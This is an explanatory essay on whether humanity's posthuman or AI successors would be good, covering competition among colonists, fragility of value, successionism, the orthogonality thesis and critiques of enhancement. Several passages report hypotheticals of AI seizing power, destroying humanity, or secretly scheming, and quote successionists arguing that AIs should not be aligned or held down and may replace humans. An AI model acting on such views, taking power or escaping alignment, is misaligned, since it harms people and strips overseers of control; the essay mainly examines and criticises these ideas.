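Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases" around stars and grow into colonies, which launch more seeds towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, colonists who linger fall behind, and eventually only those with the highest sustainable average speed remain near the frontier. Hanson uses this to predict how long colonists there stay at an oasis and how many seeds they launch, without guessing what colonists are like to begin with. Most may have wanted to build beautiful cities, but the ones who did would have fallen behind the frontier.

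The argument is about the frontier, and life in the settled regions behind it could be very different. The argument also depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the hops in Hanson's model are short, which gives selection many chances to act. If settlers cross vast distances in a single journey, there are few generations and so fewer chances. But the long-range model that the paper compares with Hanson's was not designed for speed, so competition among the settlers could change their strategy.

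In the later *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) observes that genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but that larger groups mostly compete. In his view, which kinds of descendants prevail will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Can patient people keep up?

Coordination helps only if the competitors want it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race that all the competitors would rather slow down, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. They all have a reason to reach an agreement, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier to keep. The second, harder problem is competitors who don't want to slow down. He imagines "locusts", agents who want only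 to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and who would therefore gain nothing from a truce.

Even so, people with good values may not be at a disadvantage. They can copy whatever their rivals do, according to an idea that Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption and traces to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this assumption, someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants one full of paperclips can both spend a million years gathering resources in the same way, and differ only in what they build afterwards. Bostrom's hobbyists lose because they put resources into their hobbies during the race. If they waited until it was over, they would not fall behind their rivals, and a million years is a short delay in a future that lasts a billion.

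Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would have to give that up to keep pace. Good people may refuse to lie, exploit others or cause suffering, even when doing so would help them win. They may also have frail humans to protect. And an agent that spends a million years pursuing power for the sake of something else may come to want power for its own sake. Carlsmith sees a general pressure in this direction, since agents who value the means of competing for their own sake may have an advantage.

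This argument has an obvious weakness, which he acknowledges. He can choose the rival from all possible value systems, and whatever our values are, some rival could probably beat us. That doesn't mean such a rival will ever exist.

For competition to destroy most of what we value, then, several things have to be true together:

- Agents differ in how much they sacrifice for the things we value, and their copies or descendants take after them.
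- Those sacrifices make them grow more slowly or fight less well.
- They can't avoid the handicap by waiting until the contest is over.
- Stronger rivals can take their resources, or claim most of the unowned ones first.
- The contest lasts for many generations.
- Nobody is able and willing to change the rules.

The security of property is the most disputed of these. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%. Because distances are so great, whoever reaches a star system first could guard it with few resources, unless an attacker used far more. The commenter concludes that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But if the most efficient giant structures are too slow to dodge an attack, defending them could take a great deal of resources. Good defences might also be useless against vacuum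 decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which even a weak agent might be able to set off. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are about space wars, given that none has been fought.

The rules humanity sets for itself may not bind everyone either. Bostrom's other main whimper scenario is a hostile and technologically superior alien civilization that gradually conquers or destroys ours. If humanity had suppressed its most competitive members, it might be less able to resist. Carlsmith admits that we would then lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that no one is within reach.

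A future that the locusts won might also be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might contain a constantly changing variety of strategies, somewhat like an ecosystem. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that cooperation among the strong would lead to kindness towards the weak. He thinks completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be "really, really bad", and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

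These arguments show how competition could destroy value, but the evidence for them is thin because nobody has observed a posthuman economy or a colonization race. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, says of a future with many powerful AIs that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". That uncertainty is equal reason to doubt confident predictions of a whimper and the idea that competition would protect what we value.

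### The dangers of a single winner

Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing those who have no hobbies. One society can't do this alone, because societies that spend nothing on hobbyists would overtake it, so he thinks a posthuman world might need a singleton, such as a world government. Carlsmith also concludes that the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, but he finds the prospect frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

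The same power that could prevent a whimper could also cause a shriek. In the first of Bostrom's shriek scenarios, someone uploads a human mind before anyone has built human-level AI. The upload keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness, but its intelligence is much easier to enhance than a biological brain's. Its operators can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its design. If each improvement makes the upload better at finding the next, it may become superhumanly intelligent while everyone else stays about as intelligent as before. It could then seize power and stop anyone else from uploading. The posthuman world would reflect the preferences of one egoist, and Bostrom says the worst case would be "worse than worthless".

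In his classification, a badly programmed superintelligence could cause either a bang or a shriek, even if nobody wanted that result. In the bang version, it destroys humanity, perhaps by turning the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem its makers gave it. In the shriek version, it takes over the posthuman world and pursues the faulty goals it was given.

His third scenario is an intolerant world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, which allows only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. A small group might set one up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. Even sincere and kind members would produce this outcome if they were wrong about what makes a life worthwhile and so powerful that nobody could correct them.

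Each of these worlds could be stable, technologically advanced and free from the pressure to compete. They are bad because of what their rulers want. The upload inherits the values of a human being and still uses its power to shut everyone else out, so human values don't guarantee a good future, although a ruler without them might be far worse.

### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their moral views. He argues that getting most of our values right would not be enough, because losing some of them could ruin everything else.

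His best-known example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Imagine a mind with almost all of our values but not this one. It works out which experience is best and then replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. Since the mind shares our other values, the experience might be wonderful, perhaps a great discovery or the beginning of a love affair, but nothing new would ever happen again.

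Leaving out other values does a different kind of damage. A mind that wanted our favourite feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality might forever feel that it had just helped a friend, even though it had no friends. A mind that cared about everything we value except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure this last case is possible.

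Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would explore the universe only while exploring was useful, and then exploit the best option they had found. A person choosing among restaurants does better by trying several than by always going back to the first, but someone who cares only about the food will eventually know enough to go to the best one every night. In his view, a mind can therefore succeed without getting bored, and the human taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of our evolution.

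This reply is strongest if exploration eventually stops being useful. If there is always more useful science to do, or rivals keep changing their strategies, even a mind that never gets bored may have to keep trying new things. A competitive future would then be less monotonous than one under a single secure ruler, but it would also bring back the danger that competition eliminates other things we value.

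Yudkowsky would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't imagine and whose life stories he could never understand. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is a human value. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to create varied and fascinating creatures, since they would use up metal. Nor would it notice that its goal was mistaken, because it judges every action by the number of paperclips that result. Improving on our present morals requires a standard of improvement, and Yudkowsky thinks that standard exists only in human brains.

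Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this point in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He would count it as a success if artificial or alien minds filled the future with their own weird kinds of fun. He fears that there would be no fun at all. People who tell him not to be so parochial are picturing AIs that enjoy their lives and let others enjoy theirs. Both are specific features that someone would have to build in, because a mind does not acquire them just by being intelligent.

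In a reply under the post, Christiano accepts that cosmopolitan values don't arise automatically, but disputes that an AI would care so little about us. He argues that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI that cared about us even slightly might spare us, since that would take only a tiny part of its resources. Soares answers that he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but would rather use it to help them develop until they understood friendship. A powerful being that cared about us in a similar way could turn us into something we never wanted to be.

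Even if Christiano is right, a world in which paperclips fill the galaxies and humans keep the Earth would be poor compared with what was possible, though still vastly better than extinction for the people living in it.

### How much could we afford to lose?

Whether losing one value ruins a future depends on how its good features combine. Suppose a future has ten equally important good features. Losing one removes 10% of the future's value if that value is their sum, but all of it if that value is their product. Yudkowsky's examples persuade people who already think that novelty, truth and consciousness multiply each other's worth, but the examples don't show that they do. He claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, not that this is true of every value.

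A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, can reject most of the paper's examples. On this view, endlessly repeating the best possible experience would be close to the best possible future, and the feeling of friendship would be just as good without a friend. But a universe of unconscious machines would contain no pleasure at all, and failures of this kind are more serious if hedonism is true.

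Yudkowsky's own writing allows a less demanding view. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that if aliens had evolved just these few qualities independently, "we might even want to be friends". So a good future may need only a few qualities, whether or not they are inherited from us, rather than a detailed copy of human values. The fewer qualities it needs, the more likely it is that some posthumans would have them all.

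Carlsmith suggests that every sufficiently sophisticated mind may be conscious. If so, the list could be shorter still, because nobody would have to take care to pass consciousness on. Sympathy seems less certain to arise on its own, because a mind can fully understand what others feel and use that understanding to exploit them.

The harm a mind does by lacking a value also depends on how much power it has and how hard it pursues its goals. A person who never got bored could do little damage to the universe. The mind Yudkowsky imagines ruins the future because it controls everything and always picks the same best option. If many agents shared power, and each lacked a different value, together they might preserve most of what any one of them would have neglected. That would make posthuman value less fragile than he suggests, provided that no agent took over and competition didn't make them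 all alike.

If value is fragile, people who want a good future have a strong reason to control what their successors care about. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of wanting too much of this control. Carlsmith finds parts of the accusation unconvincing but thinks Hanson has identified something that should make people who worry about AI uncomfortable.

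## The case that humanity's successors would be good by default

Some people expect humanity's successors to turn out well without anyone having to make sure of it. Many of them are successionists, who think humanity should welcome, or at least accept, AI as its successor. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a New York symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel writes that successionists believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

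Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, accuses successionists of conflating two claims. The first is that some form of succession may happen and may even be desirable, which most critics of successionism could accept. The second is that the forms of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Successors would be good by default only if the second claim is true.

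### Does evolution lead upwards?

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought he had found a law of progress. In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), he argued that everything that develops starts uniform and becomes varied. A seed becomes a tree with bark and leaves, and a tribe in which every man is a hunter, warrior and toolmaker becomes a nation of specialists. Spencer saw the same pattern in the solar system, languages and music. He had already called progress a necessity rather than an accident in *Social Statics* (1851). He thought that all evil comes from creatures being badly adapted to their conditions, and that because creatures keep adapting, evil must gradually disappear.

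If Spencer was right, our successors should be better than us simply because they come later. But greater complexity isn't always better, and evolution doesn't always produce it. Many parasites, for example, have lost organs that their ancestors had. Even Spencer argued, in *First Principles*, that evolution ends in equilibrium and that dissolution follows.

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave the classic reply in *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture. He blamed much of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution produced our immoral feelings as well as our moral ones, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution can explain both tendencies, but it gives no reason to prefer the good ones.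 Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting the "cosmic process" instead of imitating it. In a later introduction to the lecture, he compared civilization to a garden, which weeds overrun once the gardener stops work.

Huxley's argument removes one reason for expecting our successors to be good without anyone making an effort, though it doesn't show that they would be bad. It also fits Bostrom's warning about what competition could do to the hobbyists.

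The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the story of progress from biology to technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. physics and chemistry;
2. life and DNA;
3. brains;
4. technology;
5. the merger of human intelligence with technology;
6. the universe "waking up", as intelligence spreads through its matter.

According to Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", each stage of evolution uses the products of the previous one to develop faster. He writes that evolution moves towards more beauty, creativity and love as well as more intelligence.

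The early epochs are a reasonable summary of how information processing developed on the line that led to us, but not of life in general, since most organisms are still microbes. The last two epochs are mostly forecasts, and Kurzweil has no measure of love or beauty to plot against time, as he does with computing power. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, draws on a similar scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark. Life 1.0, such as a tree, depends almost entirely on its genes. Life 2.0, such as a human, can learn. Life 3.0, a machine, can redesign both its mind and its hardware. Shapiro, who used to be a successionist, still thinks there is no scientific reason that humans must always be superior to machines. But the scheme ranks living things by how much they can change, so a mind that can rewrite itself ranks highest even though it can also make itself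 worse.

Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, appeals to physics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon says that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy, and that e/acc aims to speed this up. But few people want more forest fires, though they turn stored energy into entropy very quickly. It's also unclear why e/acc would need to speed the process up if the universe already favours it so strongly.

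### Transhumanism without progress

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, complains that transhumanists have treated progress as a dogma, without explaining exactly what it means or giving strong evidence that it has happened. He argues that by some measures things have got worse. Before 1945, he says, the only notable existential risk was an asteroid or comet impact. In 2002 Bostrom listed 23 categories of risk, most created by technology. Verdoux estimates that the number of categories will have grown 12- to 23-fold between 1945 and 2045.

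That count proves little, because an author can always split one danger into several, and four of Bostrom's categories are just "something unforeseen". Verdoux's probability figures are more useful. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within 500 years at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave intelligent life only an even chance of surviving this century. Leslie and Rees were guessing, but asteroids would be the bigger danger only if their guesses of the risk were at least hundreds of times too high.

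Verdoux also thinks histories of technology tend to include the problems it solves and leave out the ones it causes. Some people first recommended petrol cars to reduce pollution, because horses were covering the streets in manure. Kurzweil suggests building police nanobots to fight "grey goo", runaway nanobots that would eat the living world. Verdoux says that if the police nanobots worked, we would be about as safe as before anyone built nanobots, "except with more anxieties".

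Yet Verdoux is a transhumanist. He thinks we should develop enhancement technologies even though they make self-destruction more likely, because it would be even more dangerous to give up the riskiest technologies, carry on as we are, or abandon civilization. He calls his position "rational capitulationism". If he is right, becoming posthuman would be better than the other options but might not be better than the present. So someone can want a posthuman future without believing that history tends toward improvement.

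### Does intelligence bring good values?

A more promising argument is that cleverer minds would have better values because they would make fewer mistakes. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similar case in detail in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, but engineers can build AIs with moral aims, so there is no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. AIs could also think much better and faster than we can. The blogger thinks current AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people.

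He also argues that keeping humans in charge would be extremely costly. He compares three possible worlds:

- an optimal world, which follows the correct moral values;
- a compromise world, which follows a bargain among reasonable values;
- an unguided world, which, like ours, doesn't follow any particular moral values.

He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. The unguided world, which he expects if humans stay in control, would then have less than 1% of the optimal world's value.

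The usual reply to the idea that intelligence brings good values is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker could use this skill just as well as a mind that wants to cure diseases, and it could learn more about the world without changing its goal.

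The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that clever minds are likely to have bad goals, or that the minds people build will have random ones. The usual ways of making an AI more intelligent may also tend to make it kinder, but that would be a fact about training, and someone would have to establish it by studying how AIs turn out.

The good behaviour of current AIs is evidence that training can make an AI behave well, but much weaker evidence that intelligence alone can, since the companies that built these AIs worked hard to make them nice. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to give AIs a virtuous character and a desire for philosophical reflection, rather than relying on intelligence alone, and he worries about amoral, profit-maximizing AIs taking control of most resources. He argues for choosing successors carefully, and thinks the default future would probably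 waste almost everything.

### What moral realism would change

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it's correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones. This makes it easier to see how intelligence could lead to good values, but the AI would still have to find those truths and care about them.

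People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Philosophers called motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation not to do it. But that motivation might be weaker than an AI's desire for paperclips. Or the AI might make no moral judgements of its own and only know which acts humans call wrong, as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

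Bentham's Bulldog says that people often keep doing things they have concluded are wrong. He suggests that if humans learned that they ought to create the world of the "repugnant conclusion", which contains a vast number of lives barely worth living, they probably wouldn't do it. He uses this to argue against leaving humans in charge. But if humans often fail to do what they know is right, an AI might too, unless its developers had made it care about being moral.

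The truths may also be hard to find. One of Bentham's Bulldog's own examples comes from population ethics. Totalists think the best population is the one with the most total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. A world that was ideal under critical-level theory might have only about 1% of the possible value by totalist standards, and the totalists' ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. If one of these theories is true, a brilliant and well-meaning successor that adopted the other could lose nearly all the possible value.

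If moral realism is false, there are no such truths for an AI to discover. Bentham's Bulldog would then want AIs to act as if they answered to a parliament of the moral views that humans would hold after ideal reflection. If 50% of humans would become totalists, for example, totalists would get half the seats. The result would probably be good by human standards, because the AIs would start from human views. But an AI that didn't care about human views would have no reason to act this way.

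### The charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human", according to a Business Insider account quoted by Scott Alexander (2024) in *Should The Future Be Human?* In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being a small program that starts up a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this to mean that AI should replace our species. Musk may have meant that, but the post is also compatible with humans living on alongside the superintelligence they started.

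Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, is more explicit. He has asked why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they become smarter. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

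Speciesism means giving someone's interests less weight just because of their species. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word by arguing that people should take the suffering of animals seriously. Sutton is surely right that DNA has no moral importance in itself. If an AI can suffer, torturing it is wrong for much the same reason that torturing a person is.

But if everyone's interests count equally, so do those of humans, and most humans have a strong interest in not dying. Singer didn't conclude that clever animals may get rid of less clever ones. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized the New York symposium, hopes for an intelligence that is "above man as man is above rodents". If this superiority entitled an AI to replace us, ours would presumably entitle us to replace rodents, and critics of speciesism object to this kind of ranking.

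Alexander imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Page would want humans to win. It would also be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property settle both cases, so people can oppose a violent takeover without claiming that humans are special.

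We can't judge a peaceful succession by rights alone. Suppose humans gradually have fewer children, without being forced to, and AIs with much better lives take their place. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that anyone who says what makes a being valuable has to admit that replacing humans could be best. This seems right, because if consciousness, love and curiosity are what matter, some possible AI has more of them than we do.

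People could still prefer humanity without claiming that it is the most valuable species. A commenter on *There are two moral worldviews* says he values his own family more than other people's, but would find it weird to say that others should value his family more than their own. This kind of loyalty has limits, since parents may feed their own child first but may not kill the neighbours' child to get the food. Similarly, loyalty to humanity might justify not building a successor, but it wouldn't justify mistreating an existing one. Totalists would object that not building happy successors could waste an enormous amount of welfare.

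Even if the charge of speciesism succeeds completely, it shows only that the successors' joy and suffering would count as much as ours, not that their future is likely to be good. If they turned out to be miserable, that would be a reason to regret having created them.

Some successionists say we should think of AIs as our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turns their child off if it does the wrong thing. Parents don't need such a button, partly because their children inherit human emotions and spend years being much weaker than the adults around them. A superintelligence might lack human emotions and be stronger than us almost from the start. Societies also limit adults' freedom to follow their own values, using police and courts to deal with anyone who tries to kill their parents.

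### Is succession inevitable?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

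Sutton concluded that either AIs or technologically augmented humans would succeed us. He encouraged people to think positively about this and consider being proud of AIs as humanity's offspring. In an essay that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil say that our only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it.

The first and last steps are the weakest. Countries can agree on limits without a world government, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to maintain, because cheating could be very profitable. As for the last step, humans dominate chimpanzees largely because we are more intelligent, but the most intelligent people rarely run their own countries. It's also unclear how soon any of this must happen. Even if Bostrom is right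 to doubt that a ban would last forever, people may have plenty of time to choose, and the eventual breakthrough could be a way to enhance existing people.

Even if succession is inevitable, it might not be good. Death may be inevitable, but doctors try to postpone it, and nobody thinks its inevitability is a reason to hurry it. If nothing anyone does can affect whether succession happens, working to bring it about is as pointless as resisting it. But people can still affect when it happens and what the successors are like. Faggella seems to accept this. On a TechTarget podcast, he predicts that humanity will probably "fade out" soon after AI becomes generally intelligent, and says the bigger question is how. He doubts we will have much control, but thinks we might arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

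Some people who believe that AI will take over don't welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes talking to someone who builds AI at a major company. He thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, and he sees no alternative to permanent rule by AI, which he called "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everybody dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also says that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids putting AIs in charge and isn't at least as bad. In his view, succession depends on a decision that people have yet to make. If enough companies decide that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, each will have more reason to build it first, which may make their prediction come true.

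### Conditions for a worthy successor

Alexander can imagine taking either side of the dispute between Page and Musk, depending on what the AIs are like. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly. They make art that we might not understand but that is still beautiful, and argue about philosophical questions that are beyond us. In his pessimistic story, an AI that isn't conscious kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He hopes that Page and the e/acc movement are thinking about several conditions that separate these futures:

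- The successors are conscious. Alexander thinks that losing consciousness for ever might be a total loss. He hopes that it is a basic feature of information processing, but fears that only a few kinds of useful processing produce it.
- They are distinct individuals. Millions of copies of an AI working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- They care about art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because that would help it make paperclips. But humans may have music only because of accidents in how our brains developed, and our art may come largely from a desire to show off.
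- They don't take over by force. He would be most willing to accept AIs that respected our basic rights.

He concludes that the kind of AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". A being could be far more intelligent than any human, and so be posthuman, without meeting any of these conditions. Anyone who insists on them has therefore given up the sufficiency claim.

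Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is less demanding than it sounds. He describes an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value, which implies that moral value follows from the other traits. Carlsmith's locusts, which only want to grow and consume resources, would be very capable and very good at surviving, so they would seem to meet this definition. But Faggella has also said that a worthy successor must be conscious, which would rule out unconscious locusts, and must have "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. At the symposium, according to Vox, he compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry it further.

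Faggella has interviewed other people about what they would require of a successor. The episode *Martin Rees*, in his series on worthy successors, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness alone seems insufficient, since Bostrom's egoistic upload is conscious and still makes the world worse. In another episode, *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith says the successor he hopes for is a wiser civilization. He sees AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly, not as a replacement for them.

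Bentham's Bulldog has a different list, because he is asking when it would be safe to give AIs power. Before handing over most important decisions, he would want:

- strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming;
- a genuine interest in finding moral truths, and skill at philosophy;
- a willingness to change their values in response to new evidence;
- preferences that otherwise stay consistent over time;
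- enough intelligence for the decisions in question;
- a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

An AI with no inner life could conceivably pass all six of these tests, and Alexander's conscious, artistic AIs might be terrible at governing. So for the future to be good, humanity's successors would have to meet some conditions from both lists, at least if they were going to hold power.

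It is easier to accept a successor if the alternative is an empty universe. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our own extinction. But if a virus or climate change were about to wipe us out, they think it might be useful to have a successor that could preserve and hand down our value. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar concession, although it rejects the idea that we should choose AI successors because they might be better than our own descendants. Such a backup helps only if it survives the disaster, and a rogue superintelligence that had killed us might want the backup's computers for itself.

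### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit thinks people become successionists because they are drawn to ideas that relieve tensions between their beliefs and feelings. Most AI developers know the arguments that their work is dangerous, but they want to think of themselves as good and don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. They may also find it sad that humans could become obsolete, and dreadful that everyone might die. People have also learned from a few centuries of experience to associate technology with better lives, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings about AI. Believing that AI is our rightful heir relieves these tensions, because it implies that AI developers are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

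He doesn't think anyone had to design this ideology. People try out combinations of existing ideas, and the comforting combinations spread. The ingredients include disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AIs as our children, and the belief that nobody can stop progress. People can also relieve the tension in other ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it's better for the good guys to build AI first.

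None of this refutes successionism, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. He believes it is false and dangerous, but says he is explaining why it might spread whether or not it's true. People can take comfort in a belief that is true, or accept a good argument for bad reasons. One commenter objects that somebody could write a very similar post about AI safety, since people who worry about AI can also see themselves as heroes trying to save the world. Kulveit replies that he has somewhat similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom.

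His explanation affects how much weight to give the opinions of AI developers, but not how strong their arguments are. If they would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, then the fact that many of them believe it is weak evidence that it's true.

Kulveit offers no data showing that this is why people become successionists, but he expects the tension to be stronger among people closer to AI development. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that fits this expectation: 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, with even more support inside the AI companies. But people can support a handover while expecting humans to live on under AI rule, so the estimate doesn't measure how many want AI to replace us. The pattern may also have other explanations, such as that people who like the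 idea of a handover are more willing to work for an AI company, or that those who work there know things about AI that outsiders don't.

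## The case that a good future must stay human

Anyone who thinks that people much like us could have a very good future rejects the necessity claim. Some critics of transhumanism go further and argue that a future is good only if it stays human. Some of these critics think posthuman lives would lack things that make our own worth living, while others accept that posthumans might live better than we do but would still prefer to keep humanity.

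### What people might lose with their limits

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, discusses three common objections to enhancement in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003): it may be unsafe, it may give some people an unfair advantage, and it may pressure everyone else to follow. He thinks an enhancement could avoid all three problems and still be a mistake. He compares complaining that the poor won't get a dehumanizing technology to complaining that the portions of contaminated food are too small.

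Part of Kass's worry is about how enhancements work. People who become braver by facing what frightens them can understand how they changed. A drug that takes away fear changes them without their doing anything, and he denies that the result is courage. He also doubts that someone with a physics textbook on a brain chip would know physics. But he accepts drugs that steady a surgeon's hands or keep a student alert, because the surgeon still operates and the student still learns. By this standard, a posthuman who filled a vast memory by studying would have earned her knowledge much as we do.

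Kass's deeper worry is about the goals. If everyone kept the body of a 30-year-old until death, he worries that sons would never surpass their fathers in strength, the old would have little reason to make way for the young, and the young might take longer to grow up. He thinks that seriousness, a taste for beauty and the ties between parents and children depend on our knowing that we will decline and die. He also thinks constant contentment would be a kind of damage, because people who can't grieve haven't loved. He writes that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being."

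These are partly predictions and could turn out to be wrong. For example, a long-lived society could limit how long anyone holds a job. The argument about contentment is more convincing, but it counts against drugs that dull people's responses. Bostrom's definition of emotional capacity includes responding with fitting feelings, so someone who felt nothing when they witnessed a murder would have lost some of that capacity.

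Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, accuses Kass of treating the natural as a guide to what is good, when nature also gave us cancer, dementia and genocide. This isn't quite fair, because in the essay Bostrom quotes, Kass himself mentions smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, and says that human nature can guide us only if something in it is good. But Kass still has to show that the good parts can't survive without our present limits. Bostrom is more convincing about Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Kass treats as the inevitable result of mastering human nature. Most people in the novel aren't posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds and made them less capable than we are.

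### Equality and designed children

Fukuyama's concern is more political. In *sorry our souls just died* (2002), an extract from his book *Our Posthuman Future*, he argues that human nature, together with religion, defines our most basic values. He fears harms that come with benefits, such as a longer life with a weaker mind, or freedom from depression with a loss of creativity. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he warns that equality might be the first thing lost. He argues that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share an essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people altered that essence, they might claim more rights than the rest. He also thinks our virtues and vices are tied together, so that without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love.

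Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either personal excellence or a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, and that posthumans could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to women and to people who aren't white without taking it from anyone else, so they might extend it to posthumans too. Equal rights also don't require equal abilities. For example, the shortest 10% of the population keep their rights even though the other 90% could band together and enslave them.

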